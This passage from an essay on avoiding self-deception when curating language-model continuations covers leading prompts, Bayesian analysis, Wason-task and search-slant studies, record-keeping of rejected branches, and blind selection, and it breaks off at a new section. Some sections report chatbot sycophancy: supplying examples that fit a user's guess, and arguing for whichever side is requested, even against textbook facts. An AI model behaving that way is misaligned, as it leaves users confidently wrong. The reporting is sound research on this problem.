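The researcher will also notice how persuasive the passages are. If the passages for a claim and the passages against it are equally persuasive, neither set is evidence for its side. The claim and its denial can't both be true, so the model has generated a persuasive case for something false.

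Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, a persuasive passage changes the odds of a claim by the ratio of how often such passages appear for true claims to how often they appear for false ones. If both rates are 85%, a researcher who thought the claim 50% likely should still think so. If the rate for false claims is only 40%, they should move to 68%. A researcher who prompts for only one side learns nothing about the rate for false claims, but adding the opposing prompt gives a rough estimate. For a better estimate, the researcher could write similar pairs of prompts for a dozen settled questions in the same field and check whether the model makes a stronger case for the right answers.

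The researcher can still follow up any mechanism or source of data that a continuation suggests, whichever framing it came from.

### How a hypothesis returns as evidence

Batista and Griffiths show that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their argument applies equally to a leading prompt.

A hypothetical person has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and given each possible hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). They pick one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tell the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with an example, the person updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the exchange repeats.

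An unbiased chatbot ignores *h*\* and draws its examples from the process that really generates the data. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the person's belief in *h* is, up to a constant,

log *p*(*h* | *d*₀) + Σ log *p*(*dᵢ* | *h*).

As *n* grows, the sum approaches *n* times the average log probability that *h* gives to real examples, so the person's belief concentrates on the hypothesis with the highest average. If the person is considering the true hypothesis, their belief in it approaches certainty.

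A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), so they are what one would expect to see if *h*\* were true. The person doesn't know this and updates as before. Averaged over everyone in this position, belief after the example is the same as belief before it:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

This happens because Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the example under the person's current beliefs. The person chose *h*\* according to those same beliefs and the chatbot drew the example from *h*\*, so each example appears exactly as often as those beliefs predict. That frequency cancels the divisor, and the group as a whole learns nothing. Each individual, however, keeps receiving examples from the hypothesis they happened to name and grows increasingly certain of it.

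In a hypothetical example, the true rule is "any three even numbers". After seeing 2-4-6, a person assigns a 60% probability to "even numbers rising by two" and 40% to the true rule. One in five triples drawn from the true rule also rises by two. If the person names the wrong rule and the chatbot supplies 8-10-12, their belief in that rule rises to 88%, and a second such triple raises it to 97%. Triples drawn from the true rule would have had an 80% chance of refuting the wrong rule on the first example and a 96% chance within two. The average belief in the wrong rule stays at 60% because people who named the true rule sometimes see the wrong one refuted.

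In this account, the person's only mistake is to assume that the examples come from the world, when they come from the person's own hypothesis. This mistake doesn't require wishful thinking. A curator reading continuations of a leading prompt can easily make it too, despite having written the prompt.

### The experiment with number triples

To test the argument, the researchers adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 people were right the first time they announced a rule, and 21 got there eventually. Those who started with a wrong answer had mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess.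 Testing a guess this way can refute it if it is broader than the real rule, but not if it is narrower, because every triple that fits a narrower guess also fits the real rule.

In the new version, the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, supplied the triples, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. The 557 participants went through three rounds, starting with 2-4-6. In each round they guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its triples.

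| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group had a chatbot with instructions to be flattering, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

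The discovery rates differed significantly across the five groups, but not between every pair. The rate was significantly lower with the default chatbot than with random triples. It was also significantly lower than with contradicting triples, but only on the one-sided test the researchers had registered (p = 0.043). The differences between contradicting and fitting triples (p = 0.143) and between fitting triples and the default could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths report no test of random against contradicting triples, but with about 100 people in each group, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed roughly one time in a hundred.

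The results for confidence were clearer. Confidence rose by similar amounts with the fitting triples and the default chatbot, and fell sharply with the others. The large drop in the random group was appropriate, since 70% of that group were still wrong at the end.

In the random group, 16% of people gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the group that saw fitting triples. Even if all the missing people had failed, the random group's discovery rate would still be around 25%, so dropouts probably don't explain its lead.

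Random triples probably work better than contradicting ones because a contradicting triple tests only the guess the person has stated. Someone who guesses "rising by two" and then sees 2-8-14 can move to "rising by equal steps", which is also wrong. A triple such as 48-6-20 rules out both, along with any other rule that requires increasing numbers. Similarly, an opposing prompt tests only the disagreement the researcher has thought of. A neutral prompt can bring up explanations that neither the original prompt nor the opposing one produces.

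The comparison makes a neutral prompt look better than it is in one respect. The random triples came from the true rule, whereas a neutral prompt samples from what a model tends to write, which may be fashionable or wrong. It keeps the researcher's hypothesis from shaping the samples but can't ensure that they're accurate. The task was also abstract, took a median of 5.4 minutes and used an assistant, so the 29.5% shouldn't be used to predict results for curators.

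### Asking again, and imagining the opposite

People who look things up also tend to choose words that match their beliefs. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, mostly about web searches, with 9,906 participants. On six topics, including the health effects of caffeine and the impact of nuclear energy, people who leaned one way wrote search terms that leaned the same way. The correlations were small, from 0.13 to 0.24, but rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had written their search terms to confirm what they believed, and leaving them out made little difference, so most people slanted their searches without meaning to.

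The researchers also assigned people at random to opposite search terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, people's beliefs differed in the direction of their search terms on all six topics. Beliefs did not differ when people thought they were seeing results for different terms but all saw the same page. The wording therefore affected beliefs through the results it brought up. ChatGPT's answers to slanted queries also shifted beliefs, even though the answers acknowledged the other side.

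Study 6 tested whether a second search corrects the slant of the first. Half of its 130 participants searched for information about caffeine twice, and the rest searched once. The final beliefs of those who searched twice matched their original beliefs at least as closely (a correlation of 0.73) as those of people who searched once (0.58). The study was small, but it gave no sign that people notice the slant and correct it. This gives curators reason to doubt that rerolling or adding another batch from their own wording will help.

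In Study 7, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some of them first considered how their beliefs might have differed had they used the opposite term. Among these people, the benefits and risks groups differed by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.67 among those who considered the question only afterwards. Imagining the opposite search removed about half of the effect and took almost no effort. But people who imagine the other results can draw only on what they already know.

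The researchers then changed the results without asking the user to do anything. In Studies 8a and 8b, participants typed their own terms into a purpose-built search engine, which showed some of them broader results. Study 9a mixed results for the person's own term with results for a balanced one. In Study 9b, 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. The researchers had instructed one version to give the most relevant answer, and another to cover pros, cons and several perspectives in about the same number of words. In all four studies, people who got the broader material ended up with different beliefs from those who got the usual answer to their own query, and found what they read just as useful and relevant. This is encouraging for sampling from several framings, which also changes what the researcher reads instead of relying on them to imagine it.

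Changing a belief does not necessarily make it more accurate. In Study 9b, the broader chatbot gave people a more favourable view of how mental abilities change with age, but Leung and Urminsky did not measure whether that view was closer to the truth. When one side has much better evidence, giving both sides equal space makes the weaker side look stronger than it is. Sampling 40 continuations for a claim and 40 against it can show how much the prompt matters, but the even split is not evidence that the question is evenly balanced.

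Leung and Urminsky also say that their findings may not apply to people with strong views. They chose caffeine partly because people's opinions about it change easily. A researcher who has spent two years on a theory may read 40 good passages against it without changing their mind.

### Older evidence on considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, these prompts reduced bias more than instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Curators do something close to providing those materials when they put opposing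 continuations on the screen.

In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of a suggested number to pull a person's own estimate toward it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it.

More counterarguments may not be better. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an event was bound to turn out as it did. They asked people to list either two or ten ways it could have turned out otherwise. Listing ten felt hard and increased the bias, presumably because people took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), reports the same effect with twelve thoughts, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

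These results need particular caution. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work, and that journals had retracted eight of his papers by January 2013. One of the eight was on a closely related subject, how easily thoughts come to mind, and its retraction notice describes the data as invalid. Replication Index's critique *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) points to unusually large effects in his unretracted articles. The 2002 experiments may be sound, but they are a weak basis for any rule about how many counterarguments to list.

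If the backfire is real, using a model might avoid it, since the researcher no longer has to struggle to think of a tenth objection. But the researcher could still make a similar mistake if the opposing continuations are weak, by concluding that there is no good case against the claim when the weakness comes from the prompt.

### Asking a model to challenge a claim

With an assistant, the researcher can skip the paired openings and ask for the case against. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested how readily six models comply with such requests in *Confirming Our Biases?*. Their 160 prompts covered ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt contained a stated belief followed by a yes-or-no question. Half also included an instruction to focus on reasons and evidence that supported the belief, or on reasons that challenged it. The researchers paired every such instruction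 with its opposite, so a model that ignored the instructions would have given the requested answer 50% of the time.

The actual rates ranged from 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked whether a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, the models gave the requested answer 75% of the time. Half of the instructions requested the textbook answer, so even if the models followed all of those, they must have contradicted the textbook at least half the time when instructed to do so. Some explanations cited spherical or hyperbolic geometry, where the angles add up to something else. A higher reasoning setting made almost no difference on the three models that offered one.

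Language models readily argue for or against a claim on request, so their arguments on either side are weak evidence. A curator shouldn't abandon an idea just because an assistant argued against it when asked.

Stating a belief without asking the model to support or challenge it had much less effect. The models' answers matched the stated belief 47% to 57% of the time, and only Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-5 Nano were significantly above 50%. Adas and colleagues measured the model's verdict, whereas the number task depended on which examples the model chose, which may explain why the default chatbot did so badly there. A model may keep its verdict and still pick examples that suit the user. Curators are more exposed to biased examples than to a changed verdict, because they rarely ask for a verdict.

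Other instructions tell a model to test a hypothesis instead of arguing against it. Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models 45 turns at Wason's game to propose triples, and the models were told whether each one fitted the hidden rule. In all eleven set-ups (a few models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning), the models mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The researchers then tried two instructions that had helped people. Under "think in opposites", the player picks a property of the last triple and proposes a new triple that reverses it. Under "dual goal", the player looks for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement.

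In the six set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the two instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the other five, thinking in opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, and the dual goal lowered it to 13%. Base models are probably more like these five, since nobody has trained them to reason before answering, so a curator may gain little from adding an instruction to look for counterexamples.

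The game also differs from most research ideas because every test gets a true answer. Jhaveri and colleagues' models improved because they were told yes or no when they tried a triple that didn't fit their guess. When a base model writes a counterexample to a theory about research groups, the researcher has to check outside the session whether it is real. Still, reversing one named property gives them something more specific to look up than a general argument against the theory would. For the loyalty claim, they might have the model continue a passage about a group whose members disliked one another and still held on to a mistaken result.

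### Laying out many lines of answer

Arguments for and against a claim may still share an unexamined assumption. All three openings about research groups rest on the assumption that small groups are slow to give up mistaken results. If that is false, comparing the three will not reveal it.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such assumptions visible. For an open question, the system generates a tree of decisions about how to read it and what to assume, and each path ends in a different answer. A user who asks whether we should fear death might first decide whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. They can follow one option to its answers, or start from an answer and trace it back to the decisions behind it. The researchers worked with an expert in each subject to decide which questions were worth asking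 and which steps were acceptable.

Fifteen students tried it, five each in philosophy, AI alignment and poetry. The philosophy students spent up to 20 minutes developing a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay. They then explored the tree for their question and revised the essay. All five made changes. One reversed their answer, another separated several readings of the question before answering, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions at the end. One student said of supplying their own examples to ChatGPT, "I think my own beliefs influence it too much".

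This is weak evidence that the tree caused the changes. Everyone used the ordinary tool first, so the revisions may partly reflect extra time on the question. No outsider judged whether the later essays were better. Some participants felt overwhelmed by the number of positions or worried about losing track of the original question.

The student who wrote about death was 100% confident at both the start and the end that death is to be feared. The tree gave them one more reason to believe it, which they said they would not have thought of alone. Ye and colleagues count this as a benefit, and for writing an essay it may be. But it shows another risk for someone trying to test a belief, who can use even a wide range of answers to find more arguments for the one they already hold.

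A curator can use this idea without the software. Before writing prompts, they list two or three assumptions that the claim and its denial share, then write a neutral opening that drops one of them. For the loyalty example, the opening could be "When small research groups discover that a result is wrong, they usually". If most continuations describe a quick correction, the curator needs to settle whether such groups are slow to correct errors at all before asking which motive is strongest.

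### Weak opponents and uneven choices

The most common mistake is probably to write a weak opposing prompt, often without noticing. An opening such as "Some people still insist that money matters more than loyalty" appears to present the other side, but writers who begin that way usually go on to rebut it, and a base model will tend to do the same. The problem is visible when opposing continuations return to the researcher's claim after a sentence or two, or when a stranger can tell from the prompts' wording which side the researcher favours. The surest remedy is to have someone who doubts the claim write the opposing prompt, or at least to ask them whether they would endorse it.

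Good prompts don't help if the researcher then picks the weakest opposing continuation to answer. They may do this in good faith, because it is easier to remember having answered a weak objection. Comparing the best passage on one side with a typical passage on the other is nearly as unfair. If the two batches are equally good, the best of 40 passages from one will beat a randomly chosen passage from the other 98% of the time. A fair comparison is best against best or random against random, and the researcher should decide which to use before reading the passages.

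Unfairness between the two sides grows when the curator generates further text from the continuations they keep. A supporting branch may get ten rounds of selection and become a polished argument, while the opposing branch stops after one paragraph. To avoid this, the curator gives each side the same number of steps and the same number of continuations per step, and at each step keeps the continuation that best argues for its side. Opposing branches that are much shorter than the supporting ones, or that end on a passage nobody would defend, suggest that the curator didn't treat the sides equally.

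## Recording the whole tree, including rejected branches

The third safeguard is to save every continuation the model generates, along with what produced it and what the researcher did with it. Without the rejected branches, nobody can check whether the researcher treated both sides equally.

Saving the whole tree takes very little storage. Janus's largest tree, at about 10,000 pages, would be roughly 30 megabytes of plain text. Getting anyone to look at the record is harder, because reading it all would take around 370 hours.

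### What to record for each branch

| Entry | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The branch this one continues, and the batch it came in | Shows which passages competed with each other |
| Full prompt | The exact text sent to the model | Lets someone sample again from the same point |
| Model and settings | Version, temperature, top-p, length limit, repetition penalties, and how many candidates the program discards | The same prompt can behave very differently under other settings |
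| Time | When the model generated it | Separates one large batch from a string of rerolls |
| Text | The whole continuation, before any trimming | Trimming is also a form of selection |
| Token probabilities | Those of the generated tokens and their main rivals, where available | Shows how close the model came to writing something else |
| Outcome | Kept, rejected or never read | A passage the curator never opened tells nothing about their judgement |
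| Hand edits | The wording before and after | Stops the model from getting credit for the curator's words |

The prompt needs its own entry because it can differ from the text on the screen. A model reads only a limited amount of text at once, so a program may cut off the beginning of a long branch before sending it. The program may also add text that the curator doesn't normally see.

### What Loom saves and what it can lose

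The original Loom interface saves trees as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. According to socketteer's description, it also has a window for each branch's metadata and marks the branches a user has visited. Both features are useful for record-keeping.

Some of Loom's other functions can damage a record of the tree. Users can delete a branch, edit it in place, or merge it with its parent, which makes two choices look like one. They can attach hidden "memory" to individual branches. They can also replace a token with one of the model's alternatives, and the passage then looks generated even though a person picked one of its words. None of this matters to someone writing a story. For edits, Loom offers a safer command that saves the new version as a sibling of the old one.

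The description doesn't list what the saved file contains, and other versions of Loom may store different things. A curator can check in five minutes. They generate three continuations, edit one, delete another, change the temperature and generate a fourth. Then they save the tree, open the file in a text editor and look for the deleted passage, the original wording of the edited one, both temperatures and the exact prompts.

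If any of these are missing, the curator can keep a second log outside the interface. A small program between Loom and the model can append every request and reply to a file, which stays intact when the curator deletes a branch in Loom. The curator still needs the Loom file as well, because the log doesn't record which passages they kept.

### Selection before the curator sees anything

Thomas Basbøll, a writing coach, used GPT-3 to help write a short essay about the sleep researcher Matthew Walker. When he posted the result on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested in the comments that he publish all the prompts and outputs, so that readers could tell his words from the model's. Basbøll did this in *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, going through the essay step by step with his own text in bold.

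The record makes Basbøll's influence on the argument easy to see. The model's first output only reported Walker's claims. Basbøll tidied it up and added the sentence "Recently, however, his work has received serious criticism from scholars." The model then described a critical paper in *Science* by Rosalind Doris, who seems not to exist. Someone who read only the finished essay might have thought the model raised the criticism unprompted.

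Basbøll also explained where he had deleted repetition and mentioned that the reference list took a few tries, though he didn't include the failed ones. This is a much better record than most people keep, but it omits most of what the model generated. Only the entry "Best of: 18" in his list of settings hints at the omission.

With this setting, OpenAI's system generated 18 completions for each request and returned only the one with the highest average log probability per token. The post reproduces about 15 outputs. If Basbøll used the setting throughout, the system generated about 270 completions and discarded about 255 that he never saw.

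Basbøll hadn't intended to select among completions. He had taken most of the settings from someone else's paper, and commenters told him that this one was expensive. Lowering it to 1 would reduce the cost of each step from about $0.25 to $0.04. One commenter added that heavy use of the setting seemed to favour short completions. Basbøll had been disappointed by how little the model wrote at one step. The setting may have been the reason, but nobody can tell without the discarded completions.

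The system's choice was not necessarily neutral, even though it chose by probability and had no information about Basbøll's opinion of Walker. After a leading prompt, the most probable passages will often follow the lead, so the setting may strengthen the effect of the framing. Curators should set it to 1, or have the program return every candidate and make the choice themselves.

### Working out the selection rate

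A curator who keeps one of 8 continuations at each of 10 steps has selected 10 of 80, or 12.5%. If they also generated and deleted five more batches of 8, the true rate is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. If the original 80 were generated with a "Best of: 18" setting, they were themselves selected from 1,440 completions, and the rate would be 10 in 1,440, or 0.7%.

A curator may reject nine passages in ten because they are clumsy or repetitive, so a low acceptance rate isn't by itself a sign of bias. Comparing how often the kept and rejected passages support the claim is more informative.

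Suppose 9 of the 10 kept passages support the claim, compared with 21 of the 70 rejected ones. A curator who picked at random from each batch would have kept 3.75 supporting passages on average, and would have kept nine or more in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tries. Picking at random within batches is the right comparison because the curator's earlier choices tend to make later batches lean toward the claim.

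So chance is a poor explanation for the curator's choices, but the supporting passages may still have been better written. A reader can check whether any of the 49 rejected passages that didn't support the claim were as good as the ones the curator kept. Without a record of the rejected passages, the reader would see only ten good passages, nine of which support the claim.

### Sampling again from a saved point

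A record also lets anyone return to the point just before a striking passage and see what the model usually writes there. They restore the full prompt and settings, generate a batch of new continuations and count how many make the same claim. They leave the original passage out of the count because the curator chose it for making that claim.

Suppose that 14 of 200 fresh continuations support the claim. The estimated share is *p̂* = 14/200, or 7%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

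(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *n* is 200 and *z* is 1.96. This gives a range of about 4% to 11%. At 7%, a curator who generated 20 continuations would have a 77% chance of seeing at least one that supported the claim, so finding one was unremarkable.

Two hundred passages of 150 tokens take more than an hour and a half to read. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either way would require about 2,500 passages, which is rarely worth the effort. Researchers usually need only to distinguish 7% from 70%, and 40 passages are enough for that.

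A passage can be typical of what the model writes after nine rounds of selection but very rare after the original prompt, so it helps to sample from several points along the branch. If the claim appears in none of 40 continuations from the original prompt, 3 of 40 after the third step, 4 of 40 after the sixth and 24 of 40 after the seventh, the text added at the seventh step probably introduced it. The curator can then check whether that text includes a hand edit.

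Editing the text before a passage and sampling again can show how much the passage depends on that text. Janus did this in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model further trained to follow instructions. The model had answered a question about whether bugs are real by concluding that each individual must decide. Janus inserted a sentence suggesting that people who believe in bugs are mistaking shadows for substance, then generated the rest again at temperature 0. The model produced the same final sentence, word for word. Janus hadn't found endings that recurred like this with the original base model.

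All of this requires access to the same model. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 in January 2024, so outsiders can no longer sample from it. A curator who expects others to check the work is better off using a model whose weights anyone can download.

### The "Are bugs real?" case

The first example in Janus's post about "mode collapse", a strong bias toward particular responses, was accurate but left the wrong impression. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar responses even at temperature 1, saying that there is no one answer. The model often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. The original base model's answers varied much more.

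A commenter then looked up the probabilities for the first word of the reply to the plain question "Are bugs real?", ignoring the line breaks before that word.

| Start of reply | Probability | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 38.46% | Yes, bugs are real |
| "There" | 35.53% | There is no simple answer |
| "B" | 12% | Bugs are real |

Another reader repeated the check and asked janus to add the 36% figure to the post. This reader had estimated from the post that the model gave the evasive answer about 90% of the time. They still thought 36% was very high for a silly answer that someone had probably picked for its silliness.

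The 99% figures may have contributed to the misunderstanding. They describe how predictable the rest of a reply is once it has begun. A reply can be almost fully determined after "There is no" even if most replies start differently. A reader who sees several near-identical replies, all marked high-confidence, could easily assume that the model writes little else.

The commenter thought the presentation was misleading, but that the post's argument didn't depend on it because the model's output really did have little variety. That seems right about mode collapse. But the other reader doubted that variety was the post's only subject, and the commenter agreed that the example could add to a generally poor opinion of the model.

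The 36% is the probability of one opening word, which usually but not always led to an evasive answer, and it applies to only one wording of the question. When the commenter asked the model to answer "clearly and concisely", it gave a straightforward answer more than 95% of the time. A plot in janus's own post shows that, for a similar question, the model was more than 50% likely to continue with "There is no" after an initial line break. According to the commenter, at temperature 0 the plain question always produced "Bugs are real", while janus's variation produced the evasive answer. Anyone quoting a rate therefore has to give the exact prompt too.

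Janus corrected a different point in the post that same month. The post had attributed the model's behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward responses that people rate highly. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus explained that OpenAI had used a slightly different method. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* later reported more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in an RLHF model. The correction left the observations in place, and others could reinterpret them because janus had named the exact model. But a copy of the post from July 2026 still doesn't include the 36% figure, so readers have to find it in the comments.

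### Records that nobody reads

In that case, the reader who revised their estimate had run the check themselves. Publishing only a failure rate may change readers' estimates less. One participant in the 2020 thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* argued that being told that only 30% of completions were correct isn't the same as seeing the other 70%. Even readers who know that a transcript is selective may not adjust their feelings about it enough. Showing every failed run would solve this but bore readers, so the participant included only some of them.

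This is one person's opinion, but other fields give reason to expect that keeping a record won't correct much by itself. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 studies from a programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. The programme had records of every study, whatever the result, but researchers were still 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published. Most of the unpublished null results were never written up.

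The records allowed Franco and colleagues to measure how many studies went unpublished. In most fields nobody knows that number, much as someone reading a finished branch doesn't know how many continuations the curator rejected. A complete tree would make it possible to count the rejected continuations, even if the curator never did.

Researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure before a clinical trial begins, so that they can't later switch to whichever outcomes look best. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. On average, the trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

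In 58 of the 67 trials, the team found problems that called for a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Public registration hadn't prevented the switching, and some editors resisted correction even after the team had done the checking for them.

Trial registries and study archives mainly protect other people from selective reporting, whereas curators are often the first people misled by their own selections. Curators can open the record of rejected passages without a journal's permission, but they have little reason to go back to it because they have already read many of those passages and decided against them.

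An incomplete record can also give false reassurance. Gaps in branch numbering suggest deletions. A session in which the curator kept nearly everything is also suspicious, because Loom users normally reject most of what they see. Where token probabilities are available, a word with near-zero probability may be an unmarked hand edit, though sampling at temperature 1 occasionally produces such words too. The surest check is to compare the tree with the external log or the bill. OpenAI charged Basbøll for his hidden completions even though they appeared nowhere in his text.

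### Reading a random sample of the rejects

Since hardly anyone will read a whole tree, curators could read a small random sample of the branches they rejected. Nobody appears to have tested whether this changes what they believe.

Before treating the kept text as support for a claim, the curator estimates what share of the rejected passages argued well against it and writes the estimate down. A program then draws 30 rejected passages at random, since a curator scrolling through the tree would probably stop at the ones they remember. Reading 30 passages of 150 tokens takes about 15 minutes. If a tenth of all the rejected passages are good counterarguments, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one. The curator then compares the share they find with their estimate, and a large gap suggests that they have been remembering the session selectively.

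Most rejected branches will be dull, and some will be nonsense. If the curator marks obvious failures during the session, with a single key for "incoherent" or "repetitive", the program can sample from the rest. The curator has to use the mark sparingly, because it also makes it easy to hide a passage they merely disagreed with. Sampling a few marked passages as well would catch this.

The same approach could help other readers if the curator printed two random rejects from the same batch next to each important kept passage. This would take far less space than the whole tree, and would answer the 2020 complaint better than a percentage because readers would see some of the failures. Köbis and Mossink's poetry experiment gives some indirect support, since readers could reliably pick out GPT-2's poems only when the researchers had chosen them at random. Evidently, selecting samples can hide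 something about how well a model writes that random samples would show.

It is hard to predict whether rereading a sample of rejected passages would weaken a curator's attachment to an idea. Curators know they rejected every passage in the sample and may remember why. A curator who thought an opposing paragraph was weak can easily find the same fault with it two days later.

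## Choosing blind, or letting someone else choose

The fourth safeguard keeps information from whoever chooses the passages. Its two main forms, blind selection and third-party selection, are both limited because anyone who reads a passage can see what it argues.

### Three ways to choose

| Arrangement | Who chooses | What the chooser doesn't know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind selection | The curator | Which prompt, model or branch produced each passage | Preparing the pool |
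| Third-party selection | Another person, by a written criterion | The same, and also the hoped-for result | The curator's knowledge of what the text is for |
| Random selection | A program | Everything, since it judges nothing | Any judgement of quality |

Random selection removes the curator's preference from the choice. But it does not correct any slant in the prompt, and it is as likely to keep a dull passage as a good one, so it is mainly useful as a comparison.

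To choose blind in the loyalty example, a program generates 40 continuations from the opening that favours loyalty and 40 from the one that favours money, without showing them to anyone. The remaining steps are the same whether the curator or another person chooses:

1. The program pools the passages, shuffles them and gives each one a number. It saves the key to the numbers in a separate file.
2. It strips out the prompt, the model's name and the time, and cuts every passage to the same length. Someone other than the chooser checks for wording that still gives the source away, such as a phrase copied from the opening.
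3. If the pool is a shortlist from an earlier session, the program adds an equal number of passages drawn at random from the rejects.
4. The chooser records each choice with a few words of explanation, marks any passage they recognise, and saves the file.
5. Only then does anyone open the key.

*Flexible Yet Fair*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post about psychology experiments, describes two roles in any blinding procedure, one for hiding the data and one for analysing them. A curator working alone can use a short script to hide the data.

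The random rejects in step 3 show whether the curator was choosing by the criterion they had in mind. Suppose the pool holds 20 passages that the curator kept and 20 random rejects, and a third party picks the best 20 by the written criterion. A third party choosing at random would pick about 10 of the curator's passages on average, and would pick 14 or more only 1.3% of the time. If the third party using the criterion also picks about 10, the curator was probably choosing for some other reason, possibly because they agreed with the passages.

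### What a passage gives away

Removing the labels hides very little when the prompts are leading. If 34 of the 40 continuations of the loyalty opening give loyalty as the main reason, and 3 of the 40 continuations of the money opening do, a reader who guessed the opening from the answer alone would guess correctly for 71 of the 80 passages.

Physicists can hide a result from themselves more easily than curators can. *A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) explains that the value of a measurement carries no information about whether it is correct, so hiding it doesn't impede the analysis. A curator has to read an argument to judge it, and the argument usually includes its conclusion. Picking passages is very close to work in which people inspect events one at a time, and Klein and Roodman, two physicists who support blind analysis, concede that "perhaps no blind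 technique" suits such work. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, quotes this concession as part of a case against the method.

Blind selection can still hide facts that a reader couldn't infer from the passage, such as which of two models wrote it, whether the curator edited it by hand, and whether it belongs to a branch the curator has already spent an hour on.

For the rest, the curator can use a criterion that doesn't depend on agreeing with the passage. "Makes a strong argument" is a poor criterion, because people tend to find arguments for their own views stronger. "Names a case or mechanism specific enough to look up" is better, because a passage on either side can meet it and two readers can check whether it does.

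It may also be possible to hide each passage's conclusion from the curator. Before rating the methods of published trials for *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues blanked out the text, tables and graphs that would have shown the raters the result of the comparison. They report no accidental unmasking. A colleague could similarly delete the sentences that name each passage's main reason, leaving the curator to judge the supporting detail. This would work for a passage that describes a case and then draws a lesson from it, but not for one that discusses its main reason, such as loyalty, throughout.

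The alternative is to use a selector who can see which side a passage takes but doesn't know which side the curator favours. The selector, whether a person or a language model, will have opinions too, but these are less likely to match the curator's. The pool has to be evenly split, because if 60 of the 80 passages blame loyalty, the selector can easily guess what the curator expects.

### Checking twenty choices

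Suppose the program forms 20 pairs, each with one passage that supports the loyalty claim and one that opposes it. The curator picks the better passage from each pair, and 16 of the 20 picks support the claim. If each pick were a coin toss, the chance of at least 16 would be

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 6,196 / 1,048,576,

or about 0.6%. The numbers in the first bracket count the ways to get exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 supporting picks. The chance of a result this lopsided in either direction is 1.2%.

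The curator therefore almost certainly prefers the supporting passages, but this alone doesn't show a bias. The supporting passages may be better argued, perhaps because the model's training data contained more good writing about loyalty than about money, or because loyalty is the better explanation.

Giving the same pairs to a selector who doesn't know the hoped-for result helps separate these possibilities. If the selector also picks about 16 supporting passages, those passages are probably better, although the two people may share a prejudice. If the selector picks only 11, the two might disagree on seven pairs, with the curator taking the supporting passage in six of them. If neither favored supporting passages more than the other, the curator would take them in at least six of seven disagreements about 6% of the time, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive. With 60 pairs and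 the same proportions, the curator would take the supporting passage in 18 of 21 disagreements, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. So 20 pairs are enough to reveal a strong preference, but usually too few to show that it is a bias.

### Poems picked by people and by chance

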